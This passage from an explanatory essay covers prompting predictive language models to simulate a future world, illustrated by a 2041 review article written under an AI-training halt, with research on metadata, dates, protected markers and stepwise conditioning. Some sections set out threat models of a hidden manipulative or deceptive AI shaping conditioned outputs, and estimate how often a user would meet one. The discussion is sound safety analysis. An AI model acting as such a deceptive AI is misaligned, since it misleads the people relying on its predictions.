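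*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a question stays the same but the description of its source changes. The benchmark has 866 questions about English-language writing between 1831 and 1930, each with a short description of the source, such as a history of Indian education published in 1922 by a nationalist physician. When GPT-5.4 was given the wrong descriptions, its scores fell by 6 to 7 points on filling gaps and on knowledge, and by 14 points on writing new passages. The description therefore affects what the model writes, especially where the author's viewpoint matters. But a chat model can follow such a description as an instruction without taking the source to be real.

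Genre can affect whether a model treats a text as true. In *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 mistook legitimate entertainment news for fake news 10.1 percentage points more often than it did legitimate hard news. The difference was 8.8 points for GPT-5.2, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash showed no comparable gap. The articles differed in content as well as genre, so the gaps may not be due to genre, but they are a reason to test a document type on the model that will continue it.

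Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, come closer to measuring whether a model accepts a premise. They found a pattern in the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B that separates true from false answers to yes-or-no questions. They then gave the model a prewritten conversation in which it seemed to describe the spiritual power of chakras and finally called itself a god. Afterwards, the pattern reversed for questions on that subject, so false answers looked true. The model's accuracy on those questions fell from 77.8% to zero, but on general facts it fell only from 99% to 95%. A science fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun produced very little change.

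This fits the advice to avoid anything that labels the text as fiction, although the story and the conversation also differed in subject and in whether the model had a role. Lampinen and colleagues interpret the reversal as role play rather than a change of belief. In a scripted argument between two models about whether they were conscious, the pattern switched back and forth with the speaker. Role play may be enough for someone using a predictor, who only needs text by an author who takes the halt for granted. But it could be fragile if the continuation introduces a second voice, such as an editor's note or a reader's reply.

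Simply stating the condition in the prompt has less effect. Sutradhar and Roger put false facts into Qwen3-8B's system prompt, the text a chat model receives before the user's message. Before any further training, the model acted on the fact in 30% of its answers, but it did so without naming the prompt as its source in only 8%. When they translated the model's internal activity into words, terms such as "false" and "wrong" appeared more often than usual. A model can therefore use a premise while still treating it as only a claim in the prompt. They also found that models act on false facts more when the facts are written in a narrative style. This seems to conflict with the science fiction story result, but a model that acts on a fact may only be going along with a story.

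None of these results compares an announced premise with an implied one in otherwise identical documents, so the case for implying the halt still depends mainly on the argument from likelihood.

### How a draft goes wrong

One common fault is cliché. Underwood and colleagues trained classifiers to measure how well a model's period writing matched its target date and how much it resembled human writing. On scales where 100 would match genuine passages, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.3 for date and 23.7 for authenticity. Its errors were mostly exaggerations. Models put "thee" and "thou" into dialogue where they didn't belong, and made female characters too pious.

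The equivalent in the 2041 review article would be to mention the treaty in every paragraph and call the present "the post-halt era". People who had lived under the treaty for twelve years would bring it up only when it affected their work. A sign of this mistake is that the continuation keeps returning to the treaty, until the article is about the treaty instead of how models store facts. The fix is to delete every mention the article doesn't need.

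A chat model can help to find such passages. When Underwood and colleagues asked reasoning models to choose between a genuine answer and a poor one that the same model had written, the models chose the genuine one 71% to 84% of the time. Hubinger and colleagues suggested training a second model to reject any prompt that it can distinguish from a real document. This works only if the second model is as good at spotting fakes as the predictor. Further training can also improve the style. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) reports fairly good period style after training on a few hundred examples. But when Underwood and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4.1 in this way, its authenticity score rose from 11.9 to 88.4 while its score for filling gaps fell from 65.6 to 38.9.

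Another mistake is to include details that suit the prompt's author too well. A sentence such as "No AI contributed to this article, and independent experts have confirmed every finding" reassures the user, but a reviewer in 2041 would have little reason to write it. The model may continue with more assurances, or start writing instructions because it predicts a longer prompt.

Supporting evidence can have the same effect. Hubinger and colleagues suggested ruling out parody by adding news reports, technical analysis from other sources and even cryptographically signed testimonials. They also noted that "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)" would suit an April Fools' post as well as a serious prompt. Such additions help when someone in the intended world would have had a reason to write them. A critical review that disputes one of the findings would probably help more than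 another endorsement, because a hoaxer has less reason to include it.

Anachronisms can be easier to spot, because the model's output may include an explanation for them. In an example from *Janus' GPT Wrangling*, the characters in a story set in Victorian times have mobile phones. GPT-3 continues the story as if it were science fiction, a dream or a simulation, and the characters start to discuss what is wrong with their world. In an article, the equivalent might be a remark that the scenario is hypothetical.

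The model can also introduce anachronisms. Hubinger and colleagues noticed that GPT-3.5 tended to use "today" to mean its own present, even when they told it to write from a future date. A continuation of the 2041 review might cite a large model from 2031, which the treaty would have prevented, or treat a dispute from 2026 as unresolved. The user should delete each slip and generate again from just before it.

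The last fault can appear in a draft that is otherwise convincing. If most documents of the chosen type are poor, a faithful imitation will be poor too. In the experiment with misleading questions that Andreas discusses, larger models gave more false answers than smaller ones under the ordinary prompt. Reynolds and McDonell give an example framed as a story, in which the narrator asks an "Expert Generator", a machine that finds the best-qualified person alive or dead, how humanity should align AI. The narrator expects a philosopher or a computer scientist and is surprised when the machine names Elon Musk, which is a reasonable plot twist but a bad way to choose an expert.

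Many real review articles summarise one study after another and then call for more research. A model that treats the halt as real may write the same kind of article, which would show no doubt about the treaty but contain nothing useful about how models store facts. The prompt's author can imitate a more selective journal, or a document type that is hard to fill with generalities, such as a detailed report of a repeated experiment. But unusually good work also lowers the probability the model assigns to a human author. The best choice may be the least selective journal that would still publish what the user wants to read.

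## Adding dates, sources and other metadata

The draft review has a title and an introduction, but a real one would also show a journal, a date and its authors' names. A few words of this metadata, or information about the document, can rule out most of the texts that might otherwise come next.

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, trained a small model on documents with their web addresses attached. They then had it continue "Paris is known for", with the influence of the address turned up by a method explained below. Under the address of a medical news site, the model wrote about "150 years of medical excellence". Under the New York Times's address it listed facts about the city, and under Reddit's it wrote informally about food and nightlife. The address changed the type of document but didn't make it accurate, as the medical version also credited Paris with the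 discovery of insulin, which happened in Toronto.

### What the model has to learn first

A date or an address helps only if the model has learned how documents that carry it differ from others. In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) deliberately taught a model such differences by putting a label, called a control code, before each training text. The model learned p(x|c), the probability of a text x given its code c, whereas an ordinary language model learns p(x), the probability of the text alone. Each code marked a specific part of the training data. According to *BOLD* (2021), a study of bias in generated text, the Wikipedia code marked text from English Wikipedia, and the codes "Opinion" and "Thought" marked text from two Reddit forums.

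CTRL had about 50 codes, and they worked only for subjects that had been labelled in its training data. *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019) compared its own method with CTRL on seven topics and found matching codes for five, but none for military matters or space. A user could still have typed "Military" before a prompt, but CTRL had not been trained on a group of documents with that label.

Dates can work in the same way. In *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) trained a version of Google's T5 model on texts that each began with their date. Many facts hold only for certain years, so they tested models with fill-in-the-blank questions, one for each year in which a fact was true. The date prefixes helped the model memorise such facts and made its predictions about future changes better calibrated, which is encouraging for prompts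 that carry a future date such as 2041.

Ordinary models make less use of a typed date. *Time Awareness in Large Language Models* (2024) tested many wordings of the date on three small models to see which best helped them recall dated events. The best wording, "It is" followed by the day, month and year, gave only 12.3% accuracy. Putting the year first made the results worse. Larger models may do better, and an author can check this by typing two different years before a question whose answer changed between them.

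Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) make the most useful comparison in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, because they prompted a model trained with website addresses and one trained without them using the same addresses. For the first 90% of training, each document began with "URL:" and its website's address. The last 10% used plain documents so that the model would also work without an address. Their 1.6-billion-parameter model matched an ordinary one trained on 50% more text.

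They then made up a suitable address for each of ten tests, such as a quiz site for questions about common knowledge, and put it before the questions. This raised the average score of the model trained with addresses from 56.7% to 57.2%, and that of the ordinary model only from 55.7% to 55.8%. The effect could be larger when the prompt contained no worked examples. On a test of common sense, the model trained with addresses scored 53.6% under the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts, and 60.9% under that of a trivia site. Ordinary training still teaches a model something about addresses, since Wikipedia's address made the output of both models less toxic, though it had more effect on the one trained with addresses.

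The invented quiz site appeared nowhere in the training data, so the model probably relied on the words in its address. Yet when Gao and colleagues replaced every address in the training data with a random string, the resulting model did just as well on the tests. Metadata seems to speed up training as long as it groups documents from the same source. But a prompt that names a nonexistent journal or website also needs meaningful words in the name, because a new random string would give the model no information about the source.

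Training with metadata can also make a model perform worse without it. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) examined this with artificial languages in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* Each text followed one of 32 grammars, defined by five choices, each between two sets of rules. The metadata named some or all of those choices and accompanied half the training texts. The researchers then gave each model the start of a text, with no metadata, and measured how often it completed the text grammatically.

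| Symbols in the prompt | Trained without metadata | Trained with three labels | Trained with five labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81% | 7% | 0% |
| 10 | 83% | 88% | 74% |
| 25 | 82% | 88% | 83% |

The models trained with three or five labels depended on them, and a five-symbol prompt was too short to replace them. With longer prompts, these models caught up, and the one trained with three labels did slightly better than the one trained without any. When Higuchi and colleagues supplied the metadata, the models trained with it predicted the text much better. An author whose model learned from labelled documents should therefore either fill in the label or write a long opening.

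Fan and colleagues found the same dependence on length with real text. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model, when trained with addresses, needed 60 billion tokens to match the scores that an ordinary model reached after 100 billion, but only on prompts that included five worked examples. Without examples there was almost no difference. They also tried Gao and colleagues' exact procedure but couldn't reproduce the reported benefit, perhaps because the training data and the testing software differed.

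Labels for topic and format didn't speed up the training, but they worked well for steering the output. To strengthen their effect, Fan and colleagues ran the model with and without the label c, and gave each possible next token t a probability proportional to:

P(t) × (P(t|c) / P(t))^γ

Here P(t) is the token's probability without the label, and γ sets the strength of the label's effect. Setting γ = 1 gives the ordinary prediction with the label. If the label makes a word three times as probable, γ = 2 makes it nine times as probable, before all the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. GPT-4o rated continuations of 50 health prompts at 9.1 out of 10 when they were generated with the labels "Health" and "Knowledge Article" at γ = 1.5, and at 8.0 without the labels. The same procedure helped an ordinary model on history but not on the health prompts.

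This might correct the problem Imran and colleagues found, that base models move less than half as far as the evidence requires, but it also exaggerates everything the model associates with the label, whether or not it belongs in the text. In one example, a model was given the labels "Fashion & Beauty" and "Personal Blog" and asked why Julius Caesar was assassinated. At γ = 2 the reason it gave was "his taste in makeup", and at γ = 4 it was that he had worn too much jewellery. The 2041 review would probably turn into an article about the treaty.

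### Typed metadata and protected markers

Anyone can type a false date at the top of a page, and the training data includes pages where novelists, hoaxers and careless website owners have done so. A predictor should therefore weight a typed date according to how often such dates have been accurate in that data.

Developers can attach more reliable metadata because they know where they found each document. A hoaxer can copy a journal's header but can't make the developers record the journal's address for a page they found elsewhere. Gao and colleagues took their addresses from such records but wrote them as ordinary text, so a web page that began with "URL:" and a false address would look the same to the model. Fan and colleagues enclosed their metadata between two new tokens that mark its start and end. If the software reserves these tokens for the developers, nobody can forge them by writing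 a web page.

In the running example, a protected marker could therefore count against a careful imitation, which typed metadata can't do. If nearly every genuine article carried the marker for a peer-reviewed journal but only one imitation in a hundred did, the weight of imitation would fall from 20 to about 0.2.

Both teams also left the metadata out of the training loss, the measure of error that training reduces, so the model learned to predict a document from its address but not to predict the address itself. This procedure doesn't directly teach the model that a particular address or date is improbable, so it may be more likely to treat a strange one as real. It could still detect a mismatch between the metadata and the text.

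*TiMoE* (2025) supplies the date as a separate input instead of putting it in the text. Its model consists of several smaller networks for different periods, and the date switches off the networks for later periods. On questions about dated facts, it was about 3% more accurate than models of similar size that received the date in the question. This method can keep later knowledge out of a text set in 2015, but the model has no network for 2041.

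In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model can learn which markers to trust. They replaced the names in questions about famous people with random aliases. Separate training texts, called definitions, stated whom each alias stood for, and each began with one of two random strings. Definitions with one string always agreed with the answers to the questions, while those with the other never did. The researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on the questions and definitions, then on definitions of new aliases without any questions. All the new definitions were correct, but the model answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions began with the reliable string.

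The effect was small, but it grew with the size of the model and disappeared when the string gave no information about reliability. When the string was right 95% of the time, it influenced the model more than whether a particular definition agreed with the answers. The researchers found no such effect when they put the definitions in the prompt, so the result applies to training on marked documents, and they have tested it only on toy data so far. When they asked directly for the name behind an alias, definitions with a string the model had never seen worked better than those with the reliable string, which remains unexplained.

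Protected markers have a weakness when the intended world is in the future. The developers of a model released in 2026 had no documents from 2041 to mark. A user who sets a protected date to 2041 hopes that the model will extend the pattern it learned from earlier years. But a capable model may also have learned that developers attach these markers, and could infer that they can't have attached this one. The marker would then be evidence that a user set it by hand. Protected markers would also become less reliable if developers later trained on invented documents that carried them.

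People who use a company's public model usually can't set such markers, so they have to rely on typing accurate metadata.

### Checking the fields against each other

For the running example, the top of the page might look like this:

> *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics*, volume 29, 2041
>
> **How language models store facts: a review of studies from 2030 to 2040**
>
> Ngozi Oyelaran, University of Ibadan
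> Tomas Lindqvist, Uppsala University
>
> Submitted February 2041; published September 2041
>
> Anthology identifier: 2041.tacl-1.17

The authors are invented, but the journal is real. It published the date experiment by Dhingra and colleagues in volume 10, in 2022, so at one volume a year it would reach volume 29 in 2041. The last line is for the web address. The ACL Anthology, an online archive of research on language and computing, includes the year and the publication in each paper's address.

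| Field | What it must agree with | A typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Date | The years in the title, the newest citation and the time since the treaty | The text says "eight years after the treaty" |
| Authors' careers | Their earlier papers, their universities and what the treaty allowed | Oyelaran, whose first paper appeared in 2032, helped to train one of the eleven older models |
| Citations | Real papers up to the present, and one another after that | A study from 2035 in volume 25 of the same journal, which should be volume 23 |
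| Journal volume | The journal's actual numbering | A volume number that was current when the prompt's author copied the header |
| Web address | The year, the journal and the article's number | An identifier that still begins with 2026 |

Citations need the most care. A model may have learned enough about real papers to detect a wrong year or a missing co-author, but it can check invented papers only against each other and the rest of the page. The reference list comes at the end of a real article, after the text the user wants, so the model will have to write it, and the user should apply the same checks to it.

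Real authors would make the page more informative, since the model could draw on what it has learned about their work. But the page could also more easily contradict known facts about them. For example, a researcher who was 70 in 2026 would be 85 when the review appeared. Invented names avoid this problem, but a review of the following decade would look odd if it mentioned nobody known in 2026. A reasonable compromise is to invent the authors and cite a few real researchers who were early in their careers in 2026.

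Each added field can make the page more believable, but it can also contradict another field. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a correct field doubles the odds that the page is genuine rather than fiction, and a contradictory one divides them by 100. The gain is one bit and the loss is about 6.6 bits, so adding a field helps on average only if its chance of causing a contradiction is below about 13%.

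That chance grows with each field, because a new field can contradict any of those already there. Suppose any two fields have a 2% chance of disagreeing. The fifth field can disagree with four others, so it has about an 8% chance of causing a contradiction. The eighth can disagree with seven, and its chance of about 13% cancels the expected gain from adding it. The tenth has about a 17% chance and does more harm than good. Careful checking lowers the 2%, so more fields can be added before the harm outweighs the gain.

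Even accurate fields can hurt performance when combined. When Fan and colleagues trained a model with both the address and a score for educational quality, it averaged 46.1% on prompts with five examples, compared with 47.8% with the address alone and 46.7% with no metadata. They suspected that the two labels sorted the documents into groups that didn't match. Finer distinctions may solve this. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that detailed quality scores and subject labels sped up training, and did so more consistently than coarse ones.

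The author can decide which fields to include by copying the journal. Leaving out a field the journal always prints looks odd, and so does adding one it never prints, such as the authors' dates of birth.

### Separating a claim from the fact that somebody made it

Even with perfect metadata, the prompt is still a page that mentions a treaty, and the model has to infer whether the treaty exists. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a system called Scientist AI that would, from the start, separate what someone wrote from whether it is true. If a statement X appears in the training data, "someone wrote X" is true even when X is false. The system would treat the truth of X as a latent variable, something it can't observe and has to infer. That variable may help explain why the person wrote X.

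*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which developers would put every record into one of two forms before training. A communication act records that a particular source said something, and where and when. One of the paper's examples is that the Flat Earth Society's website stated in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upward. The factual form is for direct measurements, the results of computer programs and proven statements. Anything else, including greetings and opinions, becomes a communication act by default, since it is a fact that somebody expressed it.

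Most interesting claims would therefore appear in the data only as things people said. To learn whether they are true, the system would use a second component, the Explainer, which suggests unobserved statements that could account for a record. If the record is that someone wrote X, the suggestions must always include "X is true". The predictor estimates how probable each suggestion is, and training rewards estimates that fit all the records together. A real treaty would explain thousands of news reports, speeches and trade figures. The claim that the Earth accelerates upward conflicts with most of the data, so it would get a probability close to zero.

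A user could then state in the factual form that governments stopped large training runs in 2029, and ask how probable another statement is given that condition. This would not require a document dated 2041, which the system might attribute to a novelist or a hoaxer. The design is close to the "omniscient narrator" that james.lucassen and evhub hoped for. The system would still infer what had probably caused the halt, but because the design uses causal models, it could in principle also answer questions about a halt imposed from outside.

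Scientist AI gives probabilities for statements rather than writing review articles, so someone who wanted to know how language models store facts would have to suggest possible findings and ask how probable each one is. They could instead ask which sentences a reviewer in 2041 would probably write, but the answer would describe what people say in that world, including their mistakes.

The factual form also may not keep its meaning in fields such as politics, where nearly all the data consists of things people said. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio acknowledged that without examples of latent variables, a system may be unable to answer questions about them. The proposed solution relies on natural language, which describes observed and unobserved things in the same words. Bengio and colleagues also expect that when many sources make a claim,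 the simplest explanation will often be that it is true. They present these as assumptions that experiments would need to confirm. The treaty is a hard case because it never happened and the system would have no records of its effects.

Sorting the data is also difficult. A false statement recorded in the factual form would mislead the system more than the same statement recorded as somebody's claim. The designers would also decide which scientific results count as facts. The 2026 paper sets requirements for the sorting but gives no complete algorithm. Its main result is a theorem about a different problem, the chance that training produces a predictor whose answers cause serious harm.

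The system is at an early stage. LawZero (2026), the nonprofit developing it, announced in July that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating its core components. Bengio and colleagues want to train the predictor from scratch, because a model that starts out by imitating people may keep some of their aims. As a cheaper experiment, they suggest training an existing language model further on sorted data to see whether its reasoning becomes more accurate.

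## Reaching a surprising state through intermediate steps

A page dated 2041 presents the model with the whole halt at once. The alternative is to lead up to it with earlier documents, each a little further from the ordinary world than the last. Each one describes an intermediate condition, which is a less surprising state on the way to the intended one. For the running example, these could be four news items:

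> In March 2027, two insurers stop covering data centres that train the largest AI models. In November 2027, talks in Geneva on reporting large training runs end without an agreement. In June 2028, eleven governments agree to keep a register of training runs, but most laboratories miss the first deadline. In April 2029, a treaty turns the register into a limit, and runs above it stop.

A reporter in April 2029 has a reason to explain the treaty, because it is news, whereas a reviewer in 2041 does not. But the prompt is now a collection of documents, and someone needs a reason to have put them together. A newspaper archive wouldn't end with a review article, though a researcher's prompt might. A university course reader could plausibly contain both the news items and the review.

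### Who writes the steps

The author can write every step. This is the method that james.lucassen and evhub assumed, with their invented press statements, news articles and papers.

The author can also write only the opening and let the model generate each step. Hubinger and colleagues considered this as a way to reach distant dates. They suggested training a model on text in date order, so that it always predicts later text from earlier text. Such a model might practice predicting only a very short time ahead, but they thought that if it could reliably predict the next minute, users could probably repeat the process to get much further.

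In the remaining procedure, the model writes several candidates for each step and the author keeps one. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Multiversal views on language models*, describe a program they built around GPT-3 for writing fiction. It displays the model's continuations as a tree, and the user picks a branch to extend. The closest proposal for predictors is in *Conditioning Generative Models with Restrictions*, where Jermyn suggests starting with very mild conditions and exploring them gradually, perhaps "one month at a time", to look for a likely and entirely human path away from advanced AI.

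### What splitting a condition can change

Small steps can make a surprising state feel more natural, but they don't make it more probable. By the chain rule of probability, the probability that ten events all happen is:

P(A₁) × P(A₂|A₁) × … × P(A₁₀|A₁, …, A₉)

Each term is the probability of one event given all the earlier ones. If there are ten terms and each is 1/4, no single step is very surprising, but the product is 1/1,048,576, or about one in a million. That is twenty bits of surprise, the same as a single event with that probability. Spelling out the route can even add to the surprise, because other routes might have led to the same treaty.

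What the steps can change is the odds between two explanations. The odds formula applies to each step in turn, so what matters is how probable the step is in a genuine history compared with a rival explanation such as fiction. Suppose each of the ten steps has a probability of 1/4 in genuine histories:

| Probability of each step in fiction | Likelihood ratio per step | Effect of ten steps on the odds that the text is genuine |
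|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 2 | Multiplied by 1,024 |
| 1/4 | 1 | None |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | Divided by 1,024 |

The genuine history is equally improbable in all three rows. In the first row, ten steps would cancel fiction's thousand-to-one advantage from the earlier calculation. In the last row, ten steps would increase that advantage to about a million to one.

An author therefore wants steps that a novelist would be less likely to write. The talks in Geneva that end without an agreement may be such a step, since real negotiations often stall and a novelist has little reason to include a meeting where nothing happens. A sequence in which every event brings the treaty closer is more typical of fiction.

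The factor of 1,024 is also optimistic, because it assumes all fiction is alike. Suppose 1% of fiction imitates dull official history so well that each step is as likely there as in a genuine history. After ten steps, nearly all the fiction that still fits the text is of this kind, and the odds have improved by a factor of only about 91. However many steps the author adds, that factor can't exceed 100. Real models may also respond less than they should. If they fall as far short as the models Imran and colleagues tested, ten steps that should multiply the odds by 1,024 would multiply them by 8 to 28.

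Intermediate steps are a poor defence against the hidden AI that james.lucassen and evhub worried about, because such an AI could almost certainly bring about every step. If the model initially assigns a 99% probability to no such AI existing, ten steps that would each have a 1/4 chance without one reduce that probability to about one in 10,600.

Jermyn argued that the order of the steps matters. A measure that delays advanced AI, such as the ban on exporting chip designs, should come before any large shift in human values, which would otherwise suggest a hidden AI. By the chain rule, the joint probability of the events is the same in whatever order the prompt lists them, so only their order in the intended world matters. An early ban in that world leaves less time for a manipulative AI to appear. Real models, however, may give less weight to whatever the prompt mentions first.

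### Letting the model write freely

It may seem that a model could talk itself into the intended world if it wrote enough of the history. An ideal predictor couldn't do this on average. Let x be the prompt, y the text that the model might write next, and W the intended world. Then:

Σ P(y|x) × P(W|x, y) = P(W|x)

The left side averages the probability of W after each possible continuation, weighted by how likely that continuation is. This average equals the probability of W before the model wrote anything, because that earlier probability already accounts for every possible continuation.

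For example, suppose the model assigns a 10% probability to the text being a genuine history rather than fiction. The next paragraph would be dull half the time in a genuine history and a quarter of the time in fiction. The model therefore writes a dull paragraph in 27.5% of runs, which raises the probability that the text is genuine to about 18%. In the other 72.5%, it writes an exciting paragraph, which lowers the probability to about 7%. The average across runs is still 10%. As the text grows longer, the runs diverge until roughly one in ten is clearly a genuine history and the rest are clearly fiction.

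Another problem is that free generation started before the halt will mostly produce likely histories, which contain no treaty. If the model assigns a treaty by 2029 a probability of one in a thousand, the user will have to generate about a thousand histories to get one with a treaty.

Real models don't keep to the average exactly. Falck and colleagues found that predictions drifted as models generated more text, and the drift won't necessarily be toward the intended world.

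Free generation also affects individual runs in a way that the average doesn't show. A model treats the text it has just written as evidence about the source, even though it may have chosen that text at random. Ortega and colleagues showed this for a single choice with their example of the prize and the frog. They also simulated a longer sequence, in which a model imitates an expert playing a gambling machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert knows which arm is best and picks it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. The model doesn't know which arm is best, so its first choice is a guess.

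When the model treated its own choices as if the expert had made them, it tended to repeat them. In two of the three runs shown, it spent most of its twenty turns on a bad arm, despite poor results. When it treated its choices as interventions, which carry no information about the best arm, it tried more arms, and by the end of all three runs it was mostly playing the best one. These few runs are only illustrative, but they show how a model can come to treat its own arbitrary early choice as strong evidence about which arm is best.

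The same could happen in a document. If the opening leaves the genre uncertain and the model happens to write one melodramatic sentence, that sentence becomes evidence that the document is a novel, which makes another melodramatic sentence more likely. This can also help the author, because a sober paragraph written by chance makes further sober paragraphs more likely.

Ortega and colleagues worked out how a language model should predict the fourth word of a text when the user wrote the first and third words and the model wrote the second. The model should use the second word as part of the text, but not as evidence about what the user knows or intends. Ordinary models use it as both. They add that this error is small when the user's own words leave little doubt about what the user knows or intends, and can be large when those words are ambiguous. An author who wants the model to write the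 intermediate steps should therefore make the type of document clear before the model writes anything.

A capable model might also detect its own writing. Hubinger and colleagues point out that if the model then predicts what it would write itself, any continuation it produces is correct. They expected this to be a problem only if the model is better at detecting its own text than at producing realistic text, but they thought detection was probably easier.

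### Choosing among continuations

Selection adds information from the author, which free generation lacks. The essay *good ai samples* treats people who work with generative models as editors and suggests measuring their contribution in bits. Choosing one of four equally likely candidates contributes two bits, so ten such choices contribute twenty.

Twenty bits is also the most this procedure can add. If the model would write a particular passage with probability p, the chance that it is among the four candidates, and so available for the author to select, is at most 4p. Each choice can therefore make a passage at most four times as likely, and ten choices can make a history at most 4¹⁰, or about a million, times as likely. This would exactly offset ten steps that each had probability 1/4.

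In practice the gain is smaller, because four candidates won't always include a suitable one. If a quarter of all continuations are suitable, the chance that at least one of four is suitable is about 68%, and the chance of succeeding ten times in a row is about 2%. This is still over 20,000 times better than one in a million, a gain of about 14.5 bits.

An author can always continue by generating more candidates until one will do. Each step then takes four candidates on average, so the whole ten-step history takes about forty. An author who instead generated complete histories would need about a million, on average, to get one with all ten steps. Working in steps doesn't make the history any more probable, but it makes it far easier to find, which is the main practical reason to do it.

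The ease of selecting text also creates a danger. Nothing in the prompt shows that the author rejected thirty other candidates, so the model treats the selected text as if it had arisen naturally. If the author always keeps the candidate that brings the treaty closest, the text becomes a run of convenient events, which fits fiction or a hidden AI better than real history. Lucassen similarly described conditions as bits of search that people use to get outcomes they like.

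It helps to be clear about what to select for. Reynolds and McDonell distinguish two kinds of uncertainty in a text. Uncertainty about the present arises because the text describes its situation incompletely, so several different situations might lie behind it. For example, a page might be genuine or fictional. Uncertainty about the future would remain even if the situation were fully known, because several things could happen next, such as the talks in Geneva succeeding or failing.

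An author can use some choices to make the text look genuine and others to bring the treaty closer. In the earlier example, each choice of the dull paragraph doubles the odds that the text is genuine. Ten such choices would raise the odds from 1:9 to about 114:1, or to about 10:1 if a few novelists write dull official history as well as real historians do. But these choices don't bring the treaty any closer. The most useful candidate paragraph would do both, for instance by having the governments adopt the register as a minor clause in a trade agreement.

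Where the author branches also matters. Sometimes the model assigns more than 99% probability to one token, and Reynolds and McDonell found that forcing an alternative there produces incoherent text. They therefore sampled different tokens until their combined probability passed a threshold, which gives more branches where the model is more uncertain. In a history of the treaty, a good place to branch would be just after "The delegates voted to", rather than halfway through the name of a country.

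They also reported that stories stayed consistent over surprisingly long stretches, although GPT-3 could read only a limited amount of text at once. Often the current passage implied enough of the earlier events, and the user could discard any branch that contradicted them. This evidence comes from five test users writing stories, which can tolerate inconsistencies that would ruin a review article.

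Continuing from a bad passage can harm everything the model writes afterwards. The post *language ex machina* quotes somebody who curated a long text from model output and, partly for this reason, never continued from a passage that made no sense. The same rule should apply to passages that make sense but read like a novel.

Selection is useful even if none of the selected text ends up in the final prompt. An author may have little idea which causes of a halt are likely under the model, but can estimate this roughly by generating a hundred continuations of the same news item and counting the outcomes. If 25 of them contain a register of training runs, the model assigns it a probability of about 1/4. The author can then write a short prompt that uses the most likely route or leaves the route open. Hubinger and colleagues thought that users could avoid conditions that are too improbable under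 the model by getting its probabilities first, at least when predicting the future. They expected this to be much harder for an altered version of the present.

### Carrying results from one prompt to the next

Instead of extending one document, a user can copy the model's output into a new prompt and run the model again. Jermyn considered doing this to generate future research. The user asks for the research of the next five years, then tells the model that this research exists today and asks for five years more. Repeating this would seem to give decades of progress without asking for research from a distant date.

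Jermyn rejected the idea because a powerful AI would almost certainly have produced any research that suddenly appeared today. Hubinger and colleagues make the same objection in terms of probability. A year of research is less likely to appear overnight than over a year, so each repetition adds to the improbability. They note that the repetition can't continue forever because the model will eventually conclude, correctly, that a predictive model wrote the research, and it may not assume that model was safe.

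The false date causes part of the trouble. In the running example, copying the 2041 review into a prompt dated 2026 would give the model fifteen years of findings with no history behind them. Keeping the original date and continuing to 2045 avoids that jump, but the accumulated improbability of the halt remains. How to link such runs safely is one of the open questions james.lucassen and evhub listed.

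A user can carry what they learn from one run to the next more safely than the text itself. Jermyn suggested asking for a post written five years from now about what researchers wish they had worked on instead. The user could then direct the next run towards that topic, which is a mild condition, without pretending that the post already exists.

Splitting a condition between separate prompts can also reduce the risk from a hidden AI, which splitting it within a single prompt can't do. james.lucassen and evhub compared the two for a plan with two independent parts, whose natural probabilities are x₁ and x₂. With n again standing for the model's initial probability that no hidden AI exists, the chance that neither run involves one is:

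nx₁ / (nx₁ + 1 − n) × nx₂ / (nx₂ + 1 − n)

Each run starts again from n, so the improbabilities don't multiply before the model compares them with the probability of a hidden AI. If n is 99% and each of ten conditions has a probability of 1/4, each separate run has about a 96% chance of being free of a hidden AI, and all ten together have about a 67% chance. With all ten conditions in one prompt, the chance is one in 10,600. According to the post, separate runs are best for unlikely plans and a single run is best for moderately likely ones, while a plan that is likely to work is better carried out in the real world.

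The comparison doesn't help with the 2041 article, because the article needs the whole history at once. A treaty that appears in one run doesn't exist in the next. Separate runs suit work that divides into parts, such as ten reviews of different subjects that each need only a mild condition. Hubinger and colleagues recommended separate runs for alignment research, but warned that if each run independently has a probability p of coming from a deceptive AI, the user should expect to meet one after about 1/p runs. The risk grows more slowly if the runs tend to be safe or unsafe together, as they would if the model already gave such AIs a definite high or low probability and only the user was unsure which.

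### What long contexts do to real models

Experiments on accumulating context measure several effects that are easy to confuse. A model may accept a premise, so that without being reminded of the treaty, it writes an article that cites no large model trained after 2029. Its answers may drift, as when four gloomy news items make the article gloomy regardless of their subject. An early mistake may also lead to later ones. If the model writes in a news item dated 2028 that the register exempts universities, it may later describe large university models that the treaty should have prevented.

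The persona experiment by Bigelow and colleagues, in which the model's behaviour changed little before it flipped, is the closest to a test of acceptance. Their formula also predicts where the flip occurs. Without any direct change to the model's internal activity, the number of examples needed is:

N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α))

Here b is the logarithm of the persona's starting odds, which is negative for an unlikely persona. γ is the strength of the examples, and α sets how quickly the effect of additional examples shrinks. When the model's activity was changed directly by different amounts, the predicted and observed flipping points had a correlation of 0.97.

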